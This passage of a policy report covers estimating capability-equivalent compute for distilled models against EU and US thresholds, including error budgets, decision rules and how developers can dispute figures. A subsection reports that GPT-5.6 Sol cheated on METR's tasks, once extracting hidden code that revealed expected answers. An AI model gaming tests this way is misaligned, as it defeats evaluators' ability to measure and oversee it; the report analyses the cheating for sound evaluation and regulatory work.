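In mathematics, the Llama models are 12.5 points apart and the student scores 27.9 points above the larger one, which gives an exponent of $27.9/12.5 = 2.23$ and $A = 8.3 \times 10^{26}$. The logistic versions replace each score $s$ with $\ln[s/(1-s)]$, after rescaling the science scores so that the 25 percent expected from guessing becomes zero.

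On science, the student's capability-equivalent compute is just below the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, with an equivalence ratio of 11 to 12. On mathematics, it is above the American threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, with a ratio of about 150 or 1,100, depending on the curve. The choice of test therefore changes $A$ by a factor of 14 to 93. The choice of curve has little effect on $A$ in science, where the student scores close to the larger Llama, but changes it by a factor of more than seven in mathematics, where the student scores far higher than that model.

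The definition requires the least compute that could match each score, but these figures don't use that minimum because Meta trained both models for much longer than is compute-optimal. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, compute-optimal models would match the two models' losses with about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ and $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If equal loss means equal scores, $A$ becomes $5$ to $6 \times 10^{24}$ in science and $3 \times 10^{26}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{27}$ in mathematics. The student remains on the same side of each threshold, but the gap between the science and mathematics figures is wider.

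Davidson and colleagues require three reference models for a fitted curve. This calculation uses only two, and a line can always be drawn exactly through two points, so the data can't test the curve's shape. Llama 3.3 also had newer instruction tuning than Llama 3.1, so part of the difference between them comes from better methods. Neither had the student's reasoning training, which probably explains much of the mathematics result. The science figures can serve as rough estimates against this particular recipe, but in mathematics the data show only that the student beats a model trained with $6.55 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The gap between the two tests probably isn't just an effect of extrapolation, since the students that Boizard and colleagues trained were also uneven when compared directly.

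### Which public models suit a reference curve

A good reference family has several sizes, one training recipe and published token counts, and was trained without a teacher model. Its largest model should exceed the legal compute threshold, so that the regulator can interpolate. Llama 3.1 nearly meets these criteria. Its largest model has 405 billion parameters, and training it on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. Ho and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, Meta didn't distil the smaller models. The family's slope is unusually low, which is a reason to check any result against another family. Llama 2 is an option for weaker students, but its largest model is too small to test either threshold directly.

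Developers often don't disclose their use of distilled data, so the following counts of public model families that contain it are minimums. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate a slope for four families, but included one of these, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, only when they allowed distilled models in the analysis. Ruan and colleagues recommend five sets of models for cheaper studies, and three include Microsoft's Phi models, which trained on synthetic text. Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 4 all have distilled smaller models. Ho and colleagues think that many recent models trained on synthetic data, and that even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may be partly distilled.

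Distilled models in a reference family distort the curve most when they are its small members, as they usually are. Distillation raises their scores, so the curve starts too high and rises too slowly. The resulting figure is too high for a student that scores above the largest reference model, because the flatter curve has to extend further to reach its score, and too low for a student that scores below that model.

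Leaked test questions are another reason to retest public models instead of relying on their published scores. Fang and colleagues found 14.1 percent of MMLU and 32 percent of MATH-500 in commonly used open training datasets.

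## Stating the error and deciding whether the threshold is crossed

The example student in the section on training loss has a loss of 1.90 nats per token. The refitted Chinchilla curve converts that to $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about twice the European threshold. If the loss is wrong by 1 percent, or 0.019 nats, the sensitivity formula from that section implies that the figure is wrong by a factor of

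$$\exp\left(\frac{0.019}{0.1783 \times 0.0828}\right) \approx 3.6$$

The formula is approximate, but solving the curve exactly gives $9.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for a loss 1 percent lower and $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a loss 1 percent higher, so an error of this size could put the student on either side of the threshold. Yet 1 percent is small by published standards, and Busbridge and colleagues report fits about that close. A regulator would need an error of no more than about half a percent to know this student's capability-equivalent compute to within a factor of two.

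### The error budget

The table lists five sources of error and the measured size of each. The last column converts each size into a factor by which $A$ could be too high or too low.

| Source | Measured size | Effect on $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the student's score | 3.6 points, for a score of 49 on 198 questions | 1.6 times |
| Fitted coefficients | 0.03 nats in the irreducible loss | 6 to 12 times, with the other constants fixed |
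| Form of the curve | Straight line or logistic curve | 1.1 times in science, 7.5 in mathematics |
| Distance beyond the largest reference model | 0.2 percent of the loss, in one 300-fold forecast | 1.3 times |
| Step from loss to test scores | About 4 points on average | Up to 10 times |

The first row is the DeepSeek student's result on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. If those questions are a random sample of similar ones, a score of $p$ on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 3.6 points here. The comparison with Meta's two Llama models put the student at 8 to $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just below the European threshold, and noise in the score alone could move that estimate above it. Repeating the test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but only a longer test reduces the error from the choice of questions. Measurements of loss have little of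 this noise.

The table's figure for the fitted coefficients comes from changing only the irreducible loss, by the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report. This method probably overstates the effect. A bootstrap varies all the constants together. The analyst draws training runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then refits the curve and solves for the student's $A$. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 90 percent of the results form a 90 percent interval. Some refits may put the irreducible loss above the student's loss, which leaves no finite $A$. The analyst should count these as above the threshold, because discarding them would bias the interval downwards.

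A bootstrap assumes that the formula is right, so its interval is likely to be too narrow far from the data. In a simulation, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*Conformalized Scaling Laws*) found that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should for predictions beyond the tested range of compute.

The curve-fitting method can also introduce a bias that more data won't remove. One of the Chinchilla methods trains models of several sizes with the same compute budget and fits a parabola to their losses to find the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives biased answers even on noise-free artificial data. For Meta's Llama 3 data, the paper estimates that the bias misallocates 6.5 percent of the largest model's training compute. This is small compared with the factor of 20 between the two published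 fits to the Chinchilla experiments.

Evidence on the fourth source, distance, is mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared scaling laws fitted to separate samples of training runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Extrapolation worked over about a tenfold range but not reliably further.

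The same experiments show how much the fitted law depends on tuning, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate. The researchers could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 settings per model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to poor settings. If a regulator tunes its smallest reference models badly, their losses will be too high and the fitted curve will fall too steeply. The curve will then predict too low a loss at the threshold, and the student's figure will also be too low.

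The best published result comes from Marin, an open research project that trained a series of models called Delphi, with budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. According to *About Delphi*, the team forecast the largest model's loss to within 0.2 percent, using 1/300 of the compute used to train it. At the example student's sensitivity, an error of that size changes $A$ by a factor of only 1.3. But one successful forecast isn't enough to establish the typical error, and the largest Delphi model used a hundredth of the compute at the European threshold.

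### Predicting test scores from smaller models

When the performance measure is a benchmark, the regulator has to predict how a reference model at the threshold would score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute.

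For about 90 percent of the questions on ARC Challenge, a science test, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 across the available answers reduced that share to about 40 percent. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability, as a scaling law might predict, but it gets the question wrong while the small model gets it right.

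A common remedy is to predict in two steps. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models, at four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths per size. They used these to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which took about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest of the 16. The first step used each large model's size and training data to predict its loss on the correct answers. The second converted that loss into a score through an S-shaped curve.

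The whole ladder took about 1 percent of the compute of the two large models. Its predictions were within 2 points of the actual scores on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, and the average error was about 4 points. Predictions of the score made directly from size and data were off by more than 30 points on average.

Both steps contributed to the error. The predicted loss was off by 5 to 7 percent on average across the tests. With the true loss as input, the second step still missed the score by nearly 4 percent of its value. The error in predicted loss also varied widely between tests. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it was 0.2 percent on MMLU and 16 percent on ARC-Easy, a science test.

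A regulator can spot many of the unreliable tests in advance. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss of their largest small model on each test fluctuated across ten copies saved near the end of training. Tests with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82.

An error of a few points can become a large error when converted to compute. The European and American thresholds are 4 points apart on Fang and colleagues' MMLU curve, so an error equal to the ladder's average could change $A$ tenfold. Near the European threshold, a 2-point error changes $A$ by more than a factor of two.

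Many tests may not follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small differences in procedure also changed the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer options.

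The 39 percent figure is a little too pessimistic for this purpose, because a regulator can still use a test on which scores jump if its reference models cover the jump. A test is unsuitable if scores rise and fall as compute increases, since the same score then corresponds to several amounts of compute.

Work from 2026 is more encouraging. Krajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly for models with up to 6.7 times the training budget of those in the fit, a much shorter extrapolation than Bhagia and colleagues attempted. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy from a model's earlier results. Its average error on 66 tests was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for logistic scaling laws. However, it is hard to use such a predictor in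 reverse to estimate compute from accuracy, and a developer would find it harder to check than a formula.

The most useful new method predicts scores on tests where small models score almost zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models hints, such as the opening of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a larger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit one formula relating accuracy to hint size and compute, then set the hint size to zero to predict the score without hints.

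One test of forecasting with hints used the Delphi models and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The largest model, trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, scored 25.9 percent. A standard scaling law fitted to models of up to $10^{20}$ FLOP missed that score by 13 points, and adding models of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP reduced the error by only one point. The best version with hints used only the models of up to $10^{20}$ FLOP and came within 3 points. In this version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each word of the answer. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

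A regulator would have to give hints only to the reference models and could test the student in the ordinary way.

The student's score should always come from testing the student, even if the developer can predict its loss accurately. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but only if they were pretrained on the same data. Adding a teacher's outputs changes that data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on tests. Later training widens the differences, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this training leads to large variation among models with similar compute.

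### Back-testing the method

Adding up separate sources of error can miss some of them. A back-test measures their combined effect on models whose compute the regulator already knows:

1. Set aside the largest reference models.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining ones, by the same procedure used for students.
3. Treat each hidden model as if it were a student, and estimate its compute from its performance.
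4. Divide the estimate by the model's actual compute, and record the logarithm of the ratio.
5. Repeat with other cut-offs and model families, and publish every error.

Fang and colleagues' five MMLU scores without retrieval are enough for a small example. The calculation below, which is original to this report, keeps their lower and upper limits for the curve and refits the slope and midpoint to the smaller models.

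| Largest model in the fit (FLOP) | Hidden model's actual compute | Distance | Estimated compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.04 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.74 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.5 times | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.4 times too low |
| $1.74 \times 10^{23}$ | $7.34 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.2 times | $4.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.8 times too low |
| $7.04 \times 10^{22}$ | $7.34 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 times | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.4 times too low |

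The error grows with distance and is always in the same direction. The European threshold is 14 times the compute of the largest model, so an estimate near it would probably be too low by a factor of two or more. There are too few models to correct for this bias safely, but a regulator should disclose it.

Varying the cut-off also shows how far the method can extrapolate. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page about a later stage of training, lets readers choose the largest budget included in the fit and see the predictions for held-out runs of $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. The predictions get worse when the cut-off drops to $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and below that the fit breaks down.

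An analyst who already knows the answer can choose the formula that gives it, even without meaning to. Marin avoided this by registering its forecast in advance. A regulator could do the same whenever it trains a larger reference model.

A distilled student's abilities are often less balanced than those of the models in the fit, and a back-test can't measure the error that this causes. The hidden models in a back-test were trained without a teacher, so their abilities are likely to be as balanced as those of the models in the fit.

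### Combining the errors

Errors in $A$ multiply, so it is easiest to combine them as logarithms. As an illustration, suppose the standard errors in $\log_{10} A$ are 0.3 for the student's score, 0.5 for the fitted coefficients and 0.4 for the form of the curve and the distance extrapolated. These correspond to factors of 2.0, 3.2 and 2.5. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is

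$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.71$$

or a factor of about 5. Now suppose that the estimate is $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the error in the logarithm follows a normal distribution, whose cumulative form is $\Phi$, the probability that the true figure exceeds the European threshold is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10}(2 \times 10^{25}) - \log_{10}(10^{25})}{0.71}\right) = \Phi(0.43) \approx 0.66$$

or about two-thirds. The 90 percent interval runs from $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. It includes the American threshold as well, which the student has about a 16 percent chance of exceeding.

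The uncertainty in the coefficients contributes most to the combined error. Removing it would reduce the combined error from 0.71 to 0.5, while measuring the student's score perfectly would reduce it only to 0.64. Using more or larger reference models would therefore help more than testing the student further.

If the errors aren't independent, the total could be larger. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 1.2, which lowers the probability to 60 percent.

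Prior knowledge about similar students can matter more. The two-thirds probability assumes that every value of $\log_{10} A$ was equally likely before the measurement. Suppose instead that $A$ is typically about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for students of this kind, with a spread as large as the measurement error. A high estimate is then more likely to be partly due to chance, and the probability falls to about one-third. A regulator that has measured many students should take their typical value and spread into account.

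### Four decision rules

A rule can turn an uncertain estimate into a decision in at least four ways. It can impose duties when the estimate itself is above the threshold, only when the lower end of the 90 percent interval is above it, or whenever the upper end is. It can also impose duties when the whole interval is above the threshold, impose none when the whole interval is below, and require testing when the interval includes the threshold.

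The table applies these rules with a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP and the combined error of 0.71. The last two columns are for students whose true figures are five times the threshold and one fifth of it.

| Rule | Duties begin at an estimate of | Decision for $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Chance of missing a student at $5 \times 10^{25}$ | Chance of wrongly covering one at $2 \times 10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
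| Point estimate | $10^{25}$ | Covered | 16% | 16% |
| Lower bound | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ | Not covered | 74% | 0.4% |
| Upper bound | $6.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Covered | 0.4% | 74% |
| Middle band | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, with tests from $6.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Tested | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The middle band has the fewest serious mistakes, but 74 percent of the student models at either of those levels would need testing. The band covers a more than 200-fold range of estimates. If the combined error fell to 0.3, the band would shrink to between $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

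The surest way to narrow the error band is to compare the distilled model directly with a reference model trained on the threshold amount of compute. The remaining error is then mostly noise in the two models' scores.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let $F$ be the cost of wrongly covering a model, $M$ the cost of wrongly missing one, and $p$ the probability that the model is above the threshold. Covering the model has the lower expected cost when

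$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If wrongly covering a model is as bad as missing one, the regulator should use the point-estimate rule, which covers any model that is more likely than not to be above the threshold. The lower-bound rule requires a probability of 95 percent, so it makes sense only if wrongly covering a model is 19 times as bad as missing one. The upper-bound rule makes sense only if missing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly covering one. A legislature that adopts either bound rule is making the corresponding judgement, even if it doesn't intend to.

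Wrongful coverage costs the developer money, causes delay, and takes up the regulator's time. These burdens are fairly predictable and fall hardest on small companies. A miss usually does no harm, because most models near the threshold are harmless, but occasionally it could allow serious harm. A miss also matters more the further the model is above the threshold. Missing a student at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP matters little, since a slightly higher threshold would have exempted it anyway. Missing one above $10^{26}$ is much worse, so a regulator should also consider the 16 percent chance of that in the example.

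Testing is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected cost of the better of the other two decisions. In the example, with $p$ at two-thirds and equal costs, covering the student has an expected cost of a third of $F$, so tests that settle the question are worthwhile if they cost less than that. If they cost a tenth of $F$, the regulator should test whenever $p$ is between 10 and 90 percent, which corresponds to estimates from about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ to $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Setting the band from such costs is better than using a conventional 90 percent interval.

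With errors as large as those measured so far, the middle band is the most defensible rule for a law with a testing stage. If the law imposes either full duties or none, the lower bound protects developers best, but it exempts most student models at five times the threshold. It also gives developers no reason to help the regulator reduce the uncertainty, because a wide interval keeps the model exempt.

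### A template for reporting the figure

A report on a student model should contain enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the calculation and for a reader to see how uncertain the result is. The entries below use the example student, with invented details where needed.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, release version and date of testing |
| Own compute | $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
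| Performance | Loss of 1.90 nats per token on a named held-out text, with a named tokenizer |
| Reference recipe | Name, year, dataset and training settings |
| Reference models | 40 models, from $10^{19}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Curve | Formula, fitting method and excluded runs, with reasons |
| Capability-equivalent compute | $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Equivalence ratio | 3.3 |
| Distance extrapolated | 20 times beyond the largest reference model |
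| Standard errors in $\log_{10} A$ | Score 0.3, coefficients 0.5, form and distance 0.4, combined 0.71 |
| 90 percent interval | $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Back-test | Actual and estimated compute of every hidden model |
| Chance of exceeding the threshold | About two-thirds for $10^{25}$ FLOP, 16 percent for $10^{26}$ |
| Decision | Test, under a middle-band rule fixed before the evaluation |

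For a benchmark, the performance entry should also give the number of questions, the number of runs and the test conditions. One significant figure is enough for the estimate, because the method is too imprecise to justify a second.

The interval should cover only errors in measuring one student against one recipe on one test. If a different recipe or test gives a different figure, the regulator should report that figure separately, with its own interval. Merging the figures into one wide interval would hide a disagreement about what to measure, which more data can't resolve.

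## How developers can dispute or shift the figure, and what guards against it

A developer whose student model is close to a compute threshold benefits from a low capability-equivalent compute figure, which exempts the model from the duties above the threshold. But the developer usually also wants high benchmark scores for its advertising. On the MMLU curve that Fang and colleagues fitted, a score of 88 percent corresponds to $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about twice the European threshold, while 85 percent corresponds to $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well below it. A developer could advertise the higher score and submit the lower one, and the three-point gap could easily look like an ordinary difference in test conditions.

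A developer can have good reasons to argue for a lower figure, since the figure depends on choices that experts disagree about, and regulators make mistakes. The dispute is legitimate if the developer is open about its choice and would accept it for every model, including those whose figures would rise. For example, it might argue that the reference recipe is out of date and propose a newer one for everybody. Privately trying six recipes and reporting only the one with the lowest result is manipulation, even if the developer ends up with the same recipe.

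A developer can also lower the figure honestly by making the model less capable. Casper and colleagues would not count compute that a developer spends only on reducing risks, so that the rule doesn't discourage such work. By the same reasoning, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data should be allowed to lower a student's figure for biology. Training the student to refuse dangerous requests should not lower the figure, because the student still has the knowledge.

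### Grounds for dispute

A developer can challenge the recipe, the tests, the fitted curve or the stated error.

| Ground | Typical argument | Evidence needed | Best time to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | A better public recipe existed when the student finished training | Results from that recipe at several compute budgets | When the regulator sets the method |
| Tests | Questions are faulty, leaked or scored unfairly | A review of each question, with every model rescored | When the regulator tests the student |
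| Fit | Another formula or selection of runs is more accurate | Better predictions for hidden reference models | When the regulator publishes or updates the curve |
| Interval | The error is too large to show that the student passes the threshold | Repeated tests and refitted curves | When the regulator makes its decision |

Developers will usually want the most efficient reference recipe available, since it needs the least compute to match the student. This will often be a reasonable request. If methods improve threefold a year, a reference curve just six months out of date makes the student's figure 1.7 times too high. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators revisit their standards every three or six months.

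If test questions leak into the student's training data, they raise its capability-equivalent compute figure. The developer therefore has a reason to prove the leak to the regulator, even though it would prefer to deny the leak when marketing the model.

A dispute about the fit needs a stricter standard, because the two published fits to the Chinchilla experiments gave figures for the example student that differed by a factor of 20. A developer who proposes a formula that gives a lower figure should have to show that it also predicts the hidden reference models better.

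### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, showed in June how much a result can depend on a scoring convention. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

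| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Both alternative estimates exceed 40 hours, the top of the standard method's interval, because that interval accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of convention. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the second row.

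Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard method puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Using benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

The same problem can affect capability-equivalent compute as well as time horizons. Suppose a student takes a test of 100 tasks on which reference models trained with $10^{24}$, $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP score 40%, 60% and 80%. The student solves 58 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 27. Its score is 58% if cheating counts as failure, 68% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 73% if cheating counts as success. The corresponding figures are $7.9 \times 10^{24}$, $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ and $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the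 student is below the European threshold if cheating counts as failure and above it otherwise.

Applying one convention to every model may not make the comparison fair. If the reference models rarely cheat, the convention changes only the student's score. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. If that isn't possible, the regulator should say in advance which convention counts, then publish the figure under each.

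### Contesting a figure in the European Union

A provider that must notify the European Commission of a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP can contest the model's classification at the same time. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act allows the provider to attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk.

A low capability-equivalent compute could support such an argument. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for actual or forecast benchmark results and mention scaling analyses as a basis for forecasts. If generating synthetic text had pushed the example student's counted compute above the threshold, its developer could submit the forecast of $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP from the section on training loss.

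The figure alone wouldn't settle the matter, because the legal question is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The guidelines say this level will change over time. A provider could therefore win the dispute with a figure above $10^{25}$ FLOP if the best models were far ahead of its own.

The guidelines place the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. They don't define "manifestly" in statistical terms. If it meant that the whole 90 percent interval had to lie below the threshold, a provider with the illustrative error from the previous section would need an estimate below $6.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it access to the file. The provider's duties continue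 while the Commission decides, so disputing the presumption doesn't delay them.

If compute from synthetic text is not added to its total, the example student triggers no presumption of systemic risk. The Commission would instead have to designate it as a model with systemic risk under Annex XIII, the Act's list of criteria, and would presumably have to justify the decision itself. Its power to gather evidence may be limited. Article 92 of the Act allows evaluations to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, or to investigate risks from models already classified as systemic. A student below the threshold fits the second purpose poorly, so the Commission would probably have to argue that it was checking compliance.

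A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Progress by other developers could well qualify, because the student may no longer be among the most advanced models. A mistake in the original curve is harder to present as new, so the provider would do better to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. On technical questions, the court generally looks for manifest errors and doesn't repeat the assessment.

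### Challenging a finding in the United States

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that wanted to use the measure would normally have to publish a proposed method and invite comments before making it binding. Developers should raise objections to the recipe and the tests at that stage, because a court may refuse to consider arguments that nobody put to the agency.

A court can set aside a finding that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain their decisions. An agency that ignored a failed back-test would be vulnerable, but one that chose between two reasonable curves and gave its reasons would probably win, since courts tend to defer to agencies on technical judgements. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer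 defer to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. A developer may therefore have a better chance of showing that the law doesn't authorise the measure than that the agency fitted the curve badly.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only with a written finding and its factual basis. If the Secretary had published methods relevant to the finding, a technical assessment would have to apply them. A developer could then compare the assessment with the published methods and point to any departure.

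The bill uses a plain compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. It would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't use this power to set a lower threshold for distilled models.

### Secrecy, proof and small developers

When the error interval includes the threshold, as in the previous section's example, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. It would be fairer to divide the burden according to who controls the evidence. The regulator should have to justify the curve, the tests and the calculation, while the developer should have to show which version it submitted, how it trained that version and how it obtained its own scores.

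Trade secrets complicate both tasks. A developer may have to reveal its own recipe to prove that a better one exists. An evaluator needs token probabilities to measure loss, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the evaluator may be able to use these to work out details of the model's architecture. The developer could calculate the loss itself and share only the total, but then the developer would see the private test text, and the evaluator would have to trust the result.

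Outside experts can resolve some of these conflicts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets named external lawyers and technical experts working for a provider see the European Commission's unredacted documents under strict confidentiality terms. The regulation covers evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines. It does not cover arguments under Article 52, but a dispute over a reference curve could use the same arrangement. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict their note-taking. Under its stricter regime for very large developers, the assessors' report would have to describe any significant limits on access.

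Small developers may be unable to afford a rebuttal. At the compute price that Heim and Koessler assume, training a new series of reference models up to $10^{25}$ FLOP to rebut the figure would cost nearly twice as much as training the example student. A large laboratory may already have suitable models. The regulator should therefore let any developer use its reference models, test results and fitting code free of charge. A small company could then check the questions or refit the curve and pay only for some staff time.

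### Choosing a favourable recipe, test or evaluator

A developer can lower the figure without any evaluator doing anything wrong, by commissioning several equally defensible evaluations and submitting only the lowest result. If the evaluations' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of 0.3 in $\log_{10} A$, the lowest of five results will on average understate $A$ by a factor of about 2.2, and the lowest of twenty by a factor of about 3.6.

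The main safeguard is for the regulator to fix the protocol before anyone tests the student, and for a public body to keep the reference curve. The developer then can't choose the recipe, and it must register every evaluation before running it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, but every auditor should have to use the same ones for the legal figure. Auditors could still use additional tests to inform their wider judgement.

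A fixed protocol is easier to prepare for. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that statistical relationships break down when policy relies on them. A developer that knows the tests can neglect the abilities they measure and concentrate on those they miss. Keeping the questions private makes this harder, especially if the regulator replaces them regularly and draws them from a wide range of subjects.

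But keeping the questions private makes it harder for a developer to find mistakes in them. A regulator could let outside experts inspect the questions on the developer's behalf and publish each set after retiring it. Testing through a company's own servers can also expose the questions, so the EU regulation allows the Commission to require a provider to switch off logging that could record an evaluation.

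An evaluator's independence depends on its funding and contracts as well as its methods. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) criticised the draft EU rules for focusing on formal contracts and overlooking research funding, free computing and seats on advisory boards. The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests, which the draft did not. Uuk also wanted experts banned from joining a provider for 12 months after their work, but the final regulation's article on experts contains no such ban.

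METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a contract can limit an otherwise independent evaluator. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator should get its access by law and keep the right to use the results.

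### Weak elicitation

A developer can get a low score without changing the model by testing it with too little computation, poor prompts or no tools. It may be hard to tell whether this was deliberate or due to a lack of effort. For example, an evaluator who didn't know that Xu and colleagues' small model does better with extra computation for checking its answers would have underestimated it.

Independent elicitation is the natural safeguard, but it requires access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model and the ability to fine-tune it. Estimating capability-equivalent compute from benchmarks requires only black-box access to a version that doesn't refuse.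 The loss method requires grey-box access, and testing whether fine-tuning brings out hidden ability requires white-box access.

The time allowed for testing can affect the figure too. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation company Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other external evaluations have taken more than 20 working days. A longer evaluation can also help a developer, because it gives the evaluator time to correct mistakes that made the model look too capable.

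The new EU regulation lets the Commission request every level of access that a provider's employees have, including the model's parameters. That should cover versions without safety restrictions, although Uuk wanted the rules to say so. The regulation's chapter on evaluations sets no minimum duration.

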